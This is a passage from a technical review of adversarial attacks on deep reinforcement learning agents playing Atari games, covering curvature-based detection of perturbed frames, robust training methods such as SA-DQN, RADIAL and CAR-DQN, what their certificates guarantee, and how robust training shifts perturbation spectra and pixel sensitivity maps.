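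In Pong, the map under compression resembles the clean one, except that its signs are reversed, which has no meaning. The quotients, 0.4934 and 0.49341, agree more closely than their errors would suggest, either by chance or because of a copying error. Compression ruined a Pong agent's play in Korkmaz's 2023 experiments, so an image change can apparently do great harm without altering the principal direction any more than chance does. However, with a control of 0.49, a real change could easily go unnoticed.

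### Altered pixels or different states

Korkmaz attributes the drop below the control to changes in the non-robust features. But each altered set consists of the states the agent reached while acting on altered images. Its principal direction can differ from the clean one because changing the pixels changes the network's gradients, or because the agent plays differently and reaches other parts of the game. The control accounts for chance but not for this change in play.

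Two further experiments could separate these causes:

- To isolate the effect of the pixels, an experimenter would record a clean run, alter each recorded image afterwards, and compute the gradients at the altered images. The agent's play and the sequence of states would stay the same. Because every altered image has a clean counterpart, chance differences between runs would also disappear, and a change with no effect would score 1 even in Pong.
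- To isolate the effect of the states, the agent would play on altered images, but the experimenter would compute the gradients at the unaltered screens, which the emulator still has. The control would again be a second clean run.

The Freeway results hint at the size of each effect. Freeway's traffic moves the same way whatever the chicken does, so an attacked run shows mostly the same screens as a clean one. If new states cause much of the change in other games, attacks should alter the direction least in Freeway. The results are consistent with this, with quotients under attack between 0.69 and 0.95 in Freeway and no higher than 0.54 elsewhere. They don't prove it, because Freeway also has the highest control and the perturbations may differ in size from game to game.

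The length of the run is another complication, because a BankHeist agent that loses its lives early contributes few screens from late in the game. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) examines a related problem in 15 methods for detecting faults during an agent's run. Many of these methods give scores that drift as an episode proceeds, even when nothing is wrong. Comparing late scores with early ones makes this drift look like a fault, and eight of the 15 methods falsely detected one in completely clean runs.

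To correct for this, they pair each faulty run with a clean run from the same seed and compare scores at the same time step. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), the benchmark they used, this reduced one detector's score from 0.90 to 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Matching by time would also remove the effect of shorter runs from the quotient. It wouldn't separate the effect of pixels from the effect of states, because the paired runs reach different states once their actions differ.

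### Detecting an attacked frame by its curvature

The quotient describes whole runs, so it can't identify an attack on a single frame. In *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023) developed a test for single-frame attacks. It uses the same function J = −log π(a), where a is the action the agent chooses on the frame it receives, and measures how far J departs from a straight line over a short step.

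For each frame s, the algorithm computes the gradient of J and takes the step

η = ε · sign(∇J) / ‖∇J‖₂

It then subtracts the value a straight line would predict from the actual value of J:

L = J(s+η) − J(s) − ∇J · η

For a small step, L is approximately ½ η · Hη, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of J with respect to the pixels. If L is negative, J curves downwards along the step. Before using the test, the experimenter records the mean and standard deviation of L over a clean run. The test flags any frame whose L is more than t standard deviations from the mean, with t chosen to give the desired rate of false alarms. The test needs one gradient and two evaluations of the network per frame.

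Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen argue that an attacker's search leaves a trace in the curvature. They model the attacker as minimising

f(s) = J(s, target) + D(s)

where J(s, target) is small when the agent is likely to take the attacker's target action, and D is a penalty that grows with the distance from the original frame. They prove that if the search ends at a local minimum of f, and the curvature of D is at most c in every direction, then the curvature of J there is at least −c in every direction.

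At a local minimum, f can't curve downwards in any direction. Its curvature is the sum of the curvatures of J and D, and D's is at most c, so J's must be at least −c. For example, the penalty D = (c/2) · ‖s − s₀‖², where s₀ is the original frame, has curvature c everywhere. If c is 0.2, J's curvature at the attacked frame is at least −0.2 in every direction. After a successful attack, the target is also the action the agent chooses, so this limit applies to the function the test measures.

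No such limit applies to a clean frame, because training adjusts the network's weights rather than the image. The theorem doesn't show that clean frames curve downwards more sharply, so the test also depends on the observation that, in the games studied, L was usually negative on clean frames and clearly larger on attacked ones. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen acknowledge that real attacks often don't end at a local minimum of f. FGSM, for example, takes a single step.

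Because L takes negative values on clean frames, the Q-values must be noticeably nonlinear over the step. If they were linear, J would be a convex function of the image and would never fall below its tangent, so L could not be negative. The linear formulas for the margin are therefore only approximate over that step.

In similar, earlier work on image classifiers, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured the curvature of the decision boundary at the point nearest each image. The average curvature was negative near natural photographs and positive near perturbed ones, and they used this difference to detect perturbations. They also found that the boundary curves along many of the same directions for different images, and that perturbations had more than twice as much of their length in 200 of these shared directions as random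 noise did.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested their method on double DQN agents in seven games and set the threshold so that 1% of clean frames caused a false alarm. They compared it with a simpler test that takes a random step and measures the change in J. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of attacked frames that each test flagged across the games.

| Attack | Curvature test | Random step |
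|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.994–1.000 | 0.413–0.990 |
| FGSM, iterated with momentum | 0.910–1.000 | 0.470–0.991 |
| Nesterov momentum | 0.865–1.000 | 0.574–0.997 |
| DeepFool | 0.860–0.996 | 0.268–0.936 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.713–0.988 | 0.119–0.785 |
| Elastic-net | 0.687–0.943 | 0.212–0.743 |

The curvature test did better in 40 of the 42 combinations of game and attack. Its detection rates fell when the attacker knew of the test, for example from 0.72 to 0.38 in Seaquest.

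A false alarm rate of 1% is high if attacks are rare. In a Pong episode of 2,000 decisions, the curvature test would raise about 20 false alarms. Sun and colleagues needed to attack only two steps to do damage in Pong. The test detected 85% of Carlini–Wagner perturbations in that game, and at that rate it would flag 1.7 of the two attacked steps on average. The test is much more useful against an attacker who perturbs every frame, because the alarms then quickly outnumber those of a clean run.

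It is also unclear how much of L's change is due to curvature. The step gets longer as the gradient gets smaller, and the gradient shrinks exponentially as the action gap grows. An attack that leaves the agent very confident in the wrong action could therefore change L just by lengthening the step. Repeating the test with a fixed step length would show how much this matters.

The attacked agent's different play is a problem here too, because the threshold comes from clean runs. If the unfamiliar states it reaches also have unusual values of L, the test might flag unperturbed frames. It would be fairer to measure the false alarm rate on the attacked run's frames as they were before perturbation.

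An earlier detector avoids part of this problem by estimating what the clean frame should look like. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a second network to predict the current frame from previous frames and actions. They compared the policy's action probabilities on the predicted frame with those on the frame it received, and treated a large difference as a sign of attack. In five Atari games, with half the steps under attack, this generally worked better than three detectors designed for single images. They counted only perturbations that changed the agent's action. Because both frames represent the same moment, a change in the agent's path matters less, provided the second network can still predict the screens that the attacked agent reaches.

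## What robust training optimises and what it certifies

A detector can flag an attacked frame, but it leaves the policy as sensitive as before. Robust training instead adjusts the network's weights so that the agent's decision on a screen also holds for every image within the perturbation budget, or at least for the worst image a search can find. Several methods do this for the same four Atari games, and some also yield a proof that particular decisions cannot change.

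### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang and colleagues model an attacked game as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. This is an ordinary Markov decision process with an added set B(s) of images that the adversary may show the agent when the true state is s. In their Atari experiments, B(s) contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most 1/255. The adversary knows the policy and follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state.

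For a fixed policy π, the value of a state under the strongest adversary satisfies

V(s) = min over s′ in B(s) of Σ π(a | s′) · expected value of [ r + γ · V(next state) ]

with the sum over the actions a. Only the agent's choice of action depends on the image s′. The equation has the same form as the Bellman equation, with a minimum over images in place of a maximum over actions. The attacker therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process of its own, in which its actions are the images it can show and its reward is the agent's with the sign reversed. A strongest adversary always exists, and an experimenter can search for it with reinforcement learning.

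Finding the best policy against such an adversary is harder, as an example from the same paper with three states and two actions shows. Action A1 keeps the game in its current state, and A2 moves it to the next state in the cycle S1 → S2 → S3 → S1. The agent earns one point for leaving S1 and one for each step it stays in S2 or S3. With γ = 0.99, earning a point at every step gives a discounted total of 100. The adversary can show the agent any of the three states in place of the true one.

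| Policy | Value in S1, S2, S3 without attack | Value under the strongest adversary |
|---|---|---|
| A2 in S1, A1 in S2 and S3 (the usual optimum) | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Either action with probability ½ | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always A1 | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always A2 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |

The adversary makes the usual optimal policy lose all its reward by showing S2 when the game is in S1, and S1 when it is in S2 or S3, so the agent always takes the wrong action. The adversary can't reduce the random policy's reward because that policy ignores the state it is shown.

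No policy in this example is best in every state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 in S2 and S3, as "always A1" does, so it must choose A1 with certainty after seeing either state. It would also have to earn something in S1, so it must choose A2 at least sometimes after seeing S1. But then the adversary can show S1 while the game is in S2 or S3, and the agent no longer earns 100 there.

The budget in this example is so large that the agent can learn nothing from its observations. At 1/255, an Atari screen still shows where everything is, which is why Li and colleagues could assume that the best actions stay the same within the budget. The theorem also concerns a policy that is best from every state at once. If the example starts in each state equally often, "always A1" averages 66.7 and the random policy averages 50. A policy with the highest such average does exist.

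Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an attack can cost. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at any state and at any image within the budget around it. This distance is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap. Then

largest loss of value ≤ 2 · [ 1 + γ / (1 − γ)² ] · (largest reward) · D

At γ = 0.99 and with rewards clipped to 1, the factor in front of D is 19,802. Values in such a game lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce the value by more than 200, and the limit is informative only if D is below about 0.01. For a greedy agent, D is 0 if no perturbation changes any action and 1 otherwise. The theorem therefore guarantees only that a greedy agent loses nothing if its actions never change. This gives a reason to penalise changes in the action, but no estimate of the loss when a few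 actions change.

### The SA-DQN penalty

SA-DQN, the robust version of DQN in the same paper, adds a penalty to the usual training loss. For a state s in which the agent currently prefers action a, the penalty is

max( max [ Q(s′, b) − Q(s′, a) ], −c )

where the inner maximum is over all images s′ in B(s) and all rival actions b. Each part has a separate role:

- The difference Q(s′, b) − Q(s′, a) is positive if a rival has overtaken a at the perturbed image, and negative if a is still ahead.
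- The inner maximum picks the image and the rival that come closest to changing the decision, or change it by the most.
- The constant c, which the paper describes only as small and positive, sets a margin. Once a leads by at least c at every image within the budget, the penalty stays at −c and has no further effect on the weights.

The training algorithm multiplies the penalty by a weight between 0.005 and 0.02 and adds it to the Bellman error.

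In the earlier worked example, two actions had a gap of 0.2, and changing every pixel by one grey level in the worst direction lowered the gap by 0.277. At a budget of one grey level (1/255), the worst-case gap is therefore −0.077 and the penalty is 0.077. With c set to 0.1, training can bring the penalty to its floor either by widening the gap to 0.377 and leaving the slopes as they are, or by keeping the gap and flattening the slopes to 36% of their former size. Both agents are then safe at one grey level, but the first changes its action at about 1.4 grey levels and the second at 2. Widening the gap protects the decision but leaves the Q-values as steep as before.

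The Bellman error limits how far training can widen the gap between two actions' Q-values, because those values still have to match the rewards. The penalty conflicts most with the Bellman error when two actions are equally good, as with the duplicate joystick actions in Pong. Their true gap is zero, but the penalty pushes the estimates at least c apart. The penalty also treats the agent's current choice as correct, even if it is bad. This is less of a problem because Zhang and colleagues left the penalty out for the first 1.5 million of the 6 million training steps.

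The inner maximum covers too many images to check one by one, so Zhang and colleagues tried two approximations. The first is projected gradient descent (PGD), the iterated gradient attack described earlier. It finds a harmful image but may miss a worse one, so the true penalty can be larger than the computed one. The second computes an upper bound on the maximum, so lowering the bound is certain to limit the true penalty.

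The simplest upper bound uses intervals. Each pixel starts as a range from its value minus ε to its value plus ε. If a unit in the first layer adds up its inputs with weights w, its output can move by at most ε · Σ|w| in either direction. Between layers, these networks set negative values to zero, which for a range means setting any negative endpoint to zero. Repeating these steps layer by layer gives each Q-value a range that is certain to contain every value it can take when the pixels stay within their ranges.

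These ranges are usually too wide, because the calculation treats the units as independent even though they depend on the same pixels. If two units both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts it between −2 and 2. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a tighter method that combines intervals with linear bounds traced back from the output. Training took about 15 hours for a vanilla agent, 40 with the gradient search and 50 with the bounds.

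### Overlapping intervals and the largest error

Oikarinen and colleagues introduced RADIAL in 2021, and it uses the cheap interval bounds directly. Li and colleagues give its penalty for an action a as a sum over the rivals b:

Σ (clean gap) · max( 0, (upper end of b's range) − (lower end of a's range) + ½ · (clean gap) )

The clean gap is Q(s, a) − Q(s, b), or zero if b has the higher Q-value. Suppose a has a Q-value of 1.0 and b has 0.8, so the clean gap is 0.2, and each value can move by 0.15 within the budget. The upper end for b is 0.95 and the lower end for a is 0.85, so the ranges overlap by 0.10. Adding half the clean gap gives 0.20, and multiplying by the clean gap gives a penalty of 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04. The penalty is zero once each range extends no more than 0.05 from its centre.

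Because of the first factor, a near-tie adds almost nothing to RADIAL's loss, whereas SA-DQN requires the same margin c everywhere. RADIAL therefore puts little pressure on the network to separate duplicate actions. This may be why it certified 89.8% of decisions in Pong, while SA-DQN certified all of them.

RADIAL is also sensitive to its margin. When Li and colleagues changed the factor of ½ to ¼ in RoadRunner, the agent's score without attack fell from 46,224 to 14,678. With ¾ the score fell to 3,992 and stayed exactly the same under two kinds of attack at three budgets. This last agent has learned almost nothing about the game, yet its impact of zero would make it the most robust in the comparison.

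CAR-DQN, the method that Li and colleagues built on their theory of the largest Bellman error, does not refer to the agent's preferred action at all. For each recorded step, it takes the usual Q-learning target y and computes

f = max over s′ in B(s) of | y − Q(s′, a) |

where a is the action the agent took. If y is 1.0 and Q(s′, a) ranges from 0.6 to 1.1 within the budget, f is 0.4. The target always comes from the true state, because the game never reveals what would follow from a perturbed image. If the true targets change little between neighbouring images, f is close to the error that the theory calls for.

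The theory also requires the maximum of f over all states, which nobody can compute. CAR-DQN replaces it with a weighted average over the training batch, in which each step's weight is proportional to exp(f/λ). At λ = 0 only the worst step counts, and at λ = ∞ all steps count equally. The standard setting, λ = 1, favours the worse steps only mildly. For example, two steps with errors of 0.4 and 0.1 get weights of 57% and 43%.

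The ablation separates two explanations for CAR-DQN's robustness, the search over perturbed images and the emphasis on the worst states. Agents trained on the ordinary average error scored −21, 0, 27 and 0 under attack in Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner. Adding the search over perturbed images, with all steps weighted equally, raised the scores to 20.7, 30.9, 1,316 and 36,760. The standard setting, which also emphasises the worst states, raised them further to 21.0, 33.2, 1,357 and 48,230. Most of the gain therefore comes from including perturbed images in training, and the ablation is weaker support for the claim that the error must be a maximum over states.

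### Scores at a budget of 1/255

For each game, the next table gives the score without attack, the score under a ten-step gradient attack at 1/255, and the action certification rate. Results marked 2020 come from Zhang and colleagues, and those marked 2024 come from Li and colleagues, who trained every robust agent for 4.5 million steps from the same finished vanilla agent. "Search" and "bounds" indicate how training approximated the worst image. WocaR-DQN (2022) adds an estimate of the worst-case value to the training target.

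| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla, 2024 | 21.0 / −21.0 / 0 | 33.9 / 0.0 / 0 | 1,317 / 22 / 0 | 41,492 / 0 / 0 |
| Half of all frames attacked, 2020 | 10.1 / −21.0 / 0 | 25.4 / 0.0 / 0 | 1,126 / 9 / 0 | 22,944 / 14 / 0 |
| SA-DQN, search, 2020 | 21.0 / 21.0 / 0 | 33.9 / 23.7 / 0 | 1,245 / 1,006 / 0 | 34,032 / 20,402 / 0 |
| SA-DQN, bounds, 2020 | 21.0 / 21.0 / 1.000 | 30.0 / 30.0 / 1.000 | 1,235 / 1,232 / 0.984 | 44,638 / 44,732 / 0.475 |
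| SA-DQN, bounds, 2024 | 21.0 / 21.0 / 1.000 | 30.0 / 30.0 / 1.000 | 1,236 / 1,232 / 0.991 | 46,372 / 44,960 / 0.819 |
| RADIAL, 2024 | 21.0 / 21.0 / 0.898 | 33.1 / 33.3 / 0.998 | 1,342 / 1,342 / 0.982 | 46,224 / 45,990 / 0.994 |
| WocaR-DQN, 2024 | 21.0 / 21.0 / 0.979 | 30.8 / 31.0 / 0.992 | 1,315 / 1,312 / 0.987 | 43,686 / 45,636 / 0.956 |
| CAR-DQN, search, 2024 | 21.0 / 21.0 / 0 | 34.0 / 33.7 / 0 | 1,307 / 1,243 / 0 | 49,700 / 43,286 / 0 |
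| CAR-DQN, bounds, 2024 | 21.0 / 21.0 / 0.986 | 33.2 / 33.2 / 0.981 | 1,350 / 1,348 / 0.974 | 49,398 / 49,456 / 0.760 |

Training the agent on attacked frames lowered its clean score in every game and gave it no protection against the attack. The methods with bounds removed almost all the damage from this attack, and a 50-step version of it did not lower SA-DQN's scores further.

How much clean score an agent loses depends on the robust training method. SA-DQN with bounds lost about four crossings in Freeway, while CAR-DQN lost less than one and also beat the vanilla agent in RoadRunner. This supports the view of Li and colleagues that an agent can be robust at 1/255 without losing points. The comparison is not quite even, because the robust agents trained for an additional 4.5 million steps and the vanilla agent did not.

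The error margins in both papers measure variation across 50 episodes, not across training runs, which can differ considerably. SA-DQN's certification rate in RoadRunner was 0.475 in one paper and 0.819 in the other. For CAR-DQN, Li and colleagues report 0.760 in their main comparison and 0.947 in an ablation with the same λ, although the two agents' scores were similar.

### Larger budgets

Li and colleagues also used changes of three and five grey levels per pixel to attack the agents trained at 1/255. They used the gradient attack and a second one, MinBest, which minimises the probability of the agent's preferred action. For the agents trained with bounds, the table gives the lower score from the two attacks, first at 3/255 and then at 5/255.

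| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 21.0 / −19.6 | 30.0 / 27.7 | 1,209 / 1,030 | 20,910 / 3,074 |
| RADIAL | 21.0 / 4.9 | 33.3 / 29.0 | 1,329 / 733 | 42,036 / 23,248 |
| WocaR-DQN | 20.5 / 20.6 | 30.6 / 29.0 | 1,302 / 1,041 | 19,386 / 6,538 |
| CAR-DQN | 21.0 / 21.0 | 32.3 / 27.6 | 1,332 / 1,191 | 28,588 / 15,592 |

Robustness often extends well past the training budget, but how far depends on the game and the method. CAR-DQN held up best in Pong and BankHeist, and RADIAL in RoadRunner. Measured robustness also depends on the attack. At 5/255 in Pong, RADIAL scored 21 under the gradient attack but 4.9 under MinBest. A high score under one attack may only mean that the attack failed to find the harmful images.

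Training at the larger budget helps against attacks but can lower the clean score. A CAR-DQN agent trained at 5/255 in RoadRunner scored at least 38,150 under both attacks at that budget, but its clean score was 42,545 instead of 49,398. RADIAL trained at 5/255 scored 34,592 under attack and had a clean score of 35,160.

### What a certificate covers

To certify a decision, the experimenter computes an upper bound on Q(s′, b) − Q(s′, a) that holds for every image s′ within the budget. If the bound is zero or less for every rival action b, no perturbation within the budget can make the agent prefer another action in that state. The action certification rate is the share of decisions in a run that pass this test.

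A low certification rate is weak evidence of vulnerability, since a decision can fail the test either because the action really can change or because the bound is too loose. Failures caused by loose bounds are common in the tables above. SA-DQN and CAR-DQN agents trained with the search kept their 21 points in Pong with a rate of 0. At 3/255, RADIAL and CAR-DQN had a rate of 0 in all four games, although their scores in Pong and Freeway had hardly changed. In one of the RoadRunner ablations, a CAR-DQN agent with λ = 0 had certificates for only 0.7% of its decisions, but the gradient attack lowered its score by only 2.5%.

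If every decision in a run has a certificate, the guarantee covers the whole run. The first action stays the same, so the game reaches the same second state, where the action again stays the same, and so on to the final score. Zhang and colleagues certified the total reward for Pong this way, but only for the starting conditions they tested.

A single missing certificate breaks this chain. The game may then enter states outside the original run, which the certification rate does not cover. Guaranteeing the score would require following every action the attacker could cause. With two possible actions at each of 30 uncertified decisions, that means checking about a billion runs. At the 2020 rate of 0.984 in BankHeist, a run of 2,000 decisions would leave 32 uncertified. Sun and colleagues' attack on an ordinary Pong agent did damage with two well-timed steps.

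Each certificate also applies to only one budget in one norm. A proof for changes of 1/255 per pixel doesn't cover a change of the same l2 length that makes one pixel much brighter. A certificate doesn't show that the action is good, since an agent that pressed the same button on every screen would have a certification rate of 1. It doesn't limit how steep the Q-values are either, since the agent with the wider gap in the worked example would get a certificate with its slopes unchanged.

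In 2021 Korkmaz stated that perturbations within 1/255 had overcome the certified defence. This can be true without contradicting any proof, because the attack may have changed actions in states that had no certificate. In the 2020 RoadRunner results, more than half of the decisions had no certificate. The statement would be much more surprising for Pong or Freeway, where SA-DQN had certificates for every decision in the tested runs. If an attack lowered the score in those runs, either the certificate calculation was wrong or the perturbation exceeded 1/255 at some pixel. Runs with other starting conditions or a separately trained agent could include uncertified states.

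An experimenter could easily check this by trying to certify the true screen at every frame where the attack changed the action. If none of those screens could be certified, the attack would show that a robustly trained agent can lose points within its own training budget even though every certificate is valid.

### Robust methods of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Li and colleagues extended their approach to PPO. The new objective approximates the largest difference between two sets of action probabilities over all states, instead of the average difference. They tested the methods on Atari games and on MuJoCo, a simulator of moving bodies, and reported better results than earlier defences with and without attacks.

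Two papers from 2026 address the weak points of the evidence so far, but neither tests on Atari. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, examined a defence that changes how the agent uses its Q-values. The agent keeps a list of all states consistent with what it has seen and done, finds each action's lowest Q-value over this list, and takes the action whose lowest value is highest. The original method applies the same pessimism to the training target. To find which part protects the agent, they trained Q-values with and without the pessimistic target and tested each set under both decision rules.

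The main test was a five-by-five grid in which a prize added 10 points, a bomb subtracted 10, and each step subtracted 1, for up to 1,000 steps. The attacker could report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. They trained 21 attackers with reinforcement learning, which is possible because the attacker's problem is an ordinary decision process. The table gives average returns over 500 repetitions, and the last column uses the lowest return in each repetition, including the unattacked run.

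| Q-values trained with | Decision rule | No attack | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | Greedy | 7 | −969 |
| Attacked data, ordinary target | Greedy | 7 | −950 |
| Attacked data, ordinary target | Pessimistic | −732 | −848 |
| Attacked data, pessimistic target | Greedy | −15 | −976 |
| Attacked data, pessimistic target | Pessimistic | −687 | −744 |

Most of the protection comes from the decision rule, since none of the trained Q-values was much safer than those of ordinary Q-learning when decisions were greedy. A map of the network's gradients would miss most of the effect of such a defence, because the Q-values can remain as sensitive as before.

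But the benefit on this grid is doubtful. The pessimistic agent was so cautious that it usually wandered until time ran out, and in 268 of the 500 repetitions it scored lowest when it was not attacked. An attack budget of one cell is very large on such a small grid. On a continuous version with a smaller budget, an agent trained with the full pessimistic method scored 3.7 without attack and 1.3 when facing attackers trained to beat it, while an ordinary agent fell from 4.1 to −18.1. Venkatesh and colleagues quote earlier Atari tests in which agents trained with the full method scored 19.9 in Pong and 28.8 in Freeway without attack, compared with 21 and 34 for ordinary agents.

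The experiments also show that testing with weak attacks can overstate robustness. On the continuous grid, a ten-step gradient attack hardly affected even the ordinary agent, which still scored 4.1, although a trained attacker could ruin it. On the discrete grid, the fully pessimistic agent averaged −159 against attackers that had no access to its list of possible states and −435 against attackers that did. Both are better than its −687 without attack, but testing only the first kind of attacker would have made the agent look much safer than it was. The Atari scores at 1/255 come from gradient attacks that treat each frame separately, so an attacker trained on whole runs might still do more damage wherever decisions are uncertified.

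A guarantee on the score itself would settle such doubts. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, develop one for agents that act on observations with added Gaussian noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker shifts the observation by a total of at most ε, the total variation distance between what the agent receives with and without the attack is at most

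2 · Φ( ε / 2σ ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε equal to σ this is 0.38. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.9 without attack, they must then average at least 0.52 under attack. In practice the clean average comes from sampled runs, so the guarantee holds with 99% confidence rather than with certainty.

The paper extends such guarantees to a performance measure that also penalises variation between runs. In Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine replacement problem, training agents to avoid risk generally raised the guaranteed return, especially at larger attack budgets, but too much caution lowered it again. To make the calculation possible, the paper assumes, as earlier work did, that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. It also covers only norms such as l1 and l2, with one budget for the whole run, whereas the Atari attacks may change every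 pixel of every frame by 1/255.

The same formula holds for an l2 budget. Changing every pixel of a single Atari frame by 1/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 length of 0.33. Keeping the total variation distance at 0.1 would then require a σ of about 1.3, which is more than the range from black to white.

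## Whether robust training moves the unstable directions

A certificate guarantees that an action stays the same within the budget, but it doesn't show where in the image a policy is still sensitive. Korkmaz studied this for SA-DDQN, the double DQN form of Zhang and colleagues' method. In a workshop paper, Korkmaz concluded that the method eliminates one set of non-robust features and creates a new set "more intrinsic to the adversarial training". The claim that robust training relocates sensitivity can mean three different things:

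- Displacement: the unstable directions of a robust policy differ from those of a vanilla policy.
- Conservation: the total sensitivity stays the same, so whatever training removes from some directions reappears in others.
- Exchange: the policy gains protection within the perturbation budget and becomes more vulnerable to changes outside it.

Displacement, conservation and exchange can each occur without the others. If training removes 90% of a policy's sensitivity and the remaining 10% ends up in new pixels, the sensitivity has been displaced but not conserved. A policy can also become more vulnerable to rotation while the directions in which it is sensitive to tiny changes stay the same, which is exchange without displacement. Korkmaz's maps and spectra mainly provide evidence about displacement, while attacks on robust agents are a better test of conservation.

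### The spectra of the smallest perturbations

*Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) compared vanilla double DQN agents with SA-DDQN agents certified for 1/255. Korkmaz used the Carlini and Wagner attack to find the smallest perturbation that changed an agent's action, with every pixel changing by less than 1/255.

Korkmaz then used the Fourier transform to express each perturbation as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns change gradually across the screen, and high-frequency patterns alternate from one pixel to the next. For each frequency f, Korkmaz added up the energy (the squared size) of all patterns whose larger spatial frequency, horizontal or vertical, equals f. There are about 8f such patterns, so even random noise would have more energy at higher f, and only the difference between the two agents is informative. In RoadRunner, BankHeist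 and Freeway, the robust agents' perturbations had a larger share of their energy at low frequencies than the non-robust agents' did.

Image classifiers show a similar shift. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used a gradient attack to perturb every test image and averaged the spectra of the successful perturbations. The energy was spread across all frequencies for an ordinary classifier, but was mostly at low frequencies, as in natural photographs, for an adversarially trained one. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also reports a shift to low frequencies, but finds that classifiers for CIFAR-10 were sensitive to both low and high frequencies, whereas those for Tiny ImageNet were sensitive mainly to low ones. This independent work makes the shift in frequency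 the most plausible part of Korkmaz's case.

Korkmaz suggests that robust policies may be more sensitive to low-frequency perturbations. The spectra don't show this, because they give only each frequency's share of a perturbation's energy. In the linear case, the smallest l2 perturbation points along d, the difference between the gradients of two Q-values, so each frequency has the same share of energy in the perturbation as in d. Suppose the low-frequency part of d has length 3 and the high-frequency part has length 10. Low frequencies then make up 9/109, or 8%, of the perturbation's energy. If robust training reduces the two lengths to 2 and 1, the low-frequency share rises to 4/5, or 80%, even though the policy has become less sensitive to both low and high frequencies.

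Yin and colleagues measured sensitivity directly by adding one wave pattern at a time, always with the same l2 length, to 1,000 test images and recording the error rate for each pattern. Adversarial training made the classifier much more robust at high frequencies but slightly less robust at the lowest ones. It made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary classifier on random noise restricted to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies. However, these perturbations were far larger than one grey level per pixel, so the result supports an exchange of high-frequency sensitivity for low-frequency sensitivity more than a shift of unstable directions within the perturbation budget. An equivalent test for Atari would add each pattern to the screens of both agents and record how often their actions change.

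Korkmaz's spectra for vanilla and robust policies may also come from different sets of states. A vanilla policy has a harmful perturbation within 1/255 at nearly every state, while a robust policy can have one only at states without a certificate. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, only 1.6% of decisions in BankHeist and none in Freeway lacked a certificate. The robust spectra may therefore describe a few unusual states, and Korkmaz doesn't report how many perturbations each average includes. Computing both spectra on the same states would remove this difference. Yin and colleagues also warn that the statistics of adversarial perturbations depend on how the attacker constructs them.

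### Blacking out one pixel at a time

Korkmaz's 2021 paper also introduced two maps, KMAP and HMAP, that test each pixel separately. Let Z(s) be the screen s with pixel (i, j) set to zero, and let a be the action the agent chooses on the unaltered screen. Let a′ be the action it chooses on Z(s). The KMAP value of the pixel is

K(i, j) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

Both Q-values come from the unaltered screen. K is zero if blacking out the pixel doesn't change the action. Otherwise, it is the amount by which the network rates the new action below the old one, so it is never negative. HMAP uses the softmax probabilities π instead:

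H(i, j) = −Σ π(s, b) · log π(Z(s), b)

with the sum over all actions b. Both algorithms add the values for each pixel to a running total.

Blacking out a pixel with a brightness of 200 changes it by 200 grey levels. SA-DDQN's training and certificates cover changes of only one grey level, so they give no guarantee about blacked-out pixels. Neither map can detect sensitivity at pixels that are already black, because blacking them out changes nothing. The maps also show the effect of blacking out single pixels, whereas an unstable direction usually combines tiny changes to many pixels.

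In RoadRunner, the vanilla agent's KMAP highlights several rows in a part of the screen that the agent can't enter. The robust agent's KMAP highlights a column elsewhere. In Freeway, the vanilla KMAP highlights the area where the agent plays, while the robust KMAP shows a regular grid. Korkmaz hypothesised that robust training separates a policy's vulnerability from the features that matter for playing well. The Freeway result fits this hypothesis, but the RoadRunner result doesn't, because the vanilla agent was already sensitive to a part of the screen it can't enter. The grid in Freeway may also come from the network's design, since the first layer of such networks usually scans the image in steps of several pixels.

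Korkmaz reports BankHeist as the exception. The vanilla and robust agents are both sensitive to a small block of pixels that Korkmaz identifies as the fuel gauge, and Korkmaz concludes that this vulnerability survives robust training. However, the block covers pixels 3–7 by 23–25 in the vanilla map and 6–10 by 29–31 in the robust map, so the two blocks have the same shape but share no pixels. The sensitivity therefore moved if we compare the maps pixel by pixel, but not if we compare them by object. The player loses a life when the fuel runs out, so some sensitivity to the gauge is reasonable.

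### How concentrated the pixel maps are

Korkmaz measures how concentrated a map is by dividing its l1 norm by its l2 norm. If m pixels have the same value and all others are zero, this ratio is √m, so its square gives an effective number of pixels. Korkmaz also applies a softmax to the map's values and computes the entropy of the result, which is low when a few pixels receive nearly all the weight. In the table below, each cell gives the vanilla value followed by the robust one, and the effective number of pixels is computed from the KMAP ratio.

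| Game | KMAP ratio | Effective pixels | KMAP entropy | HMAP ratio | HMAP entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 53.7 / 20.5 | 2,887 / 419 | 8.829 / 0.081 | 84.00 / 83.92 | 8.862 / 0.568 |
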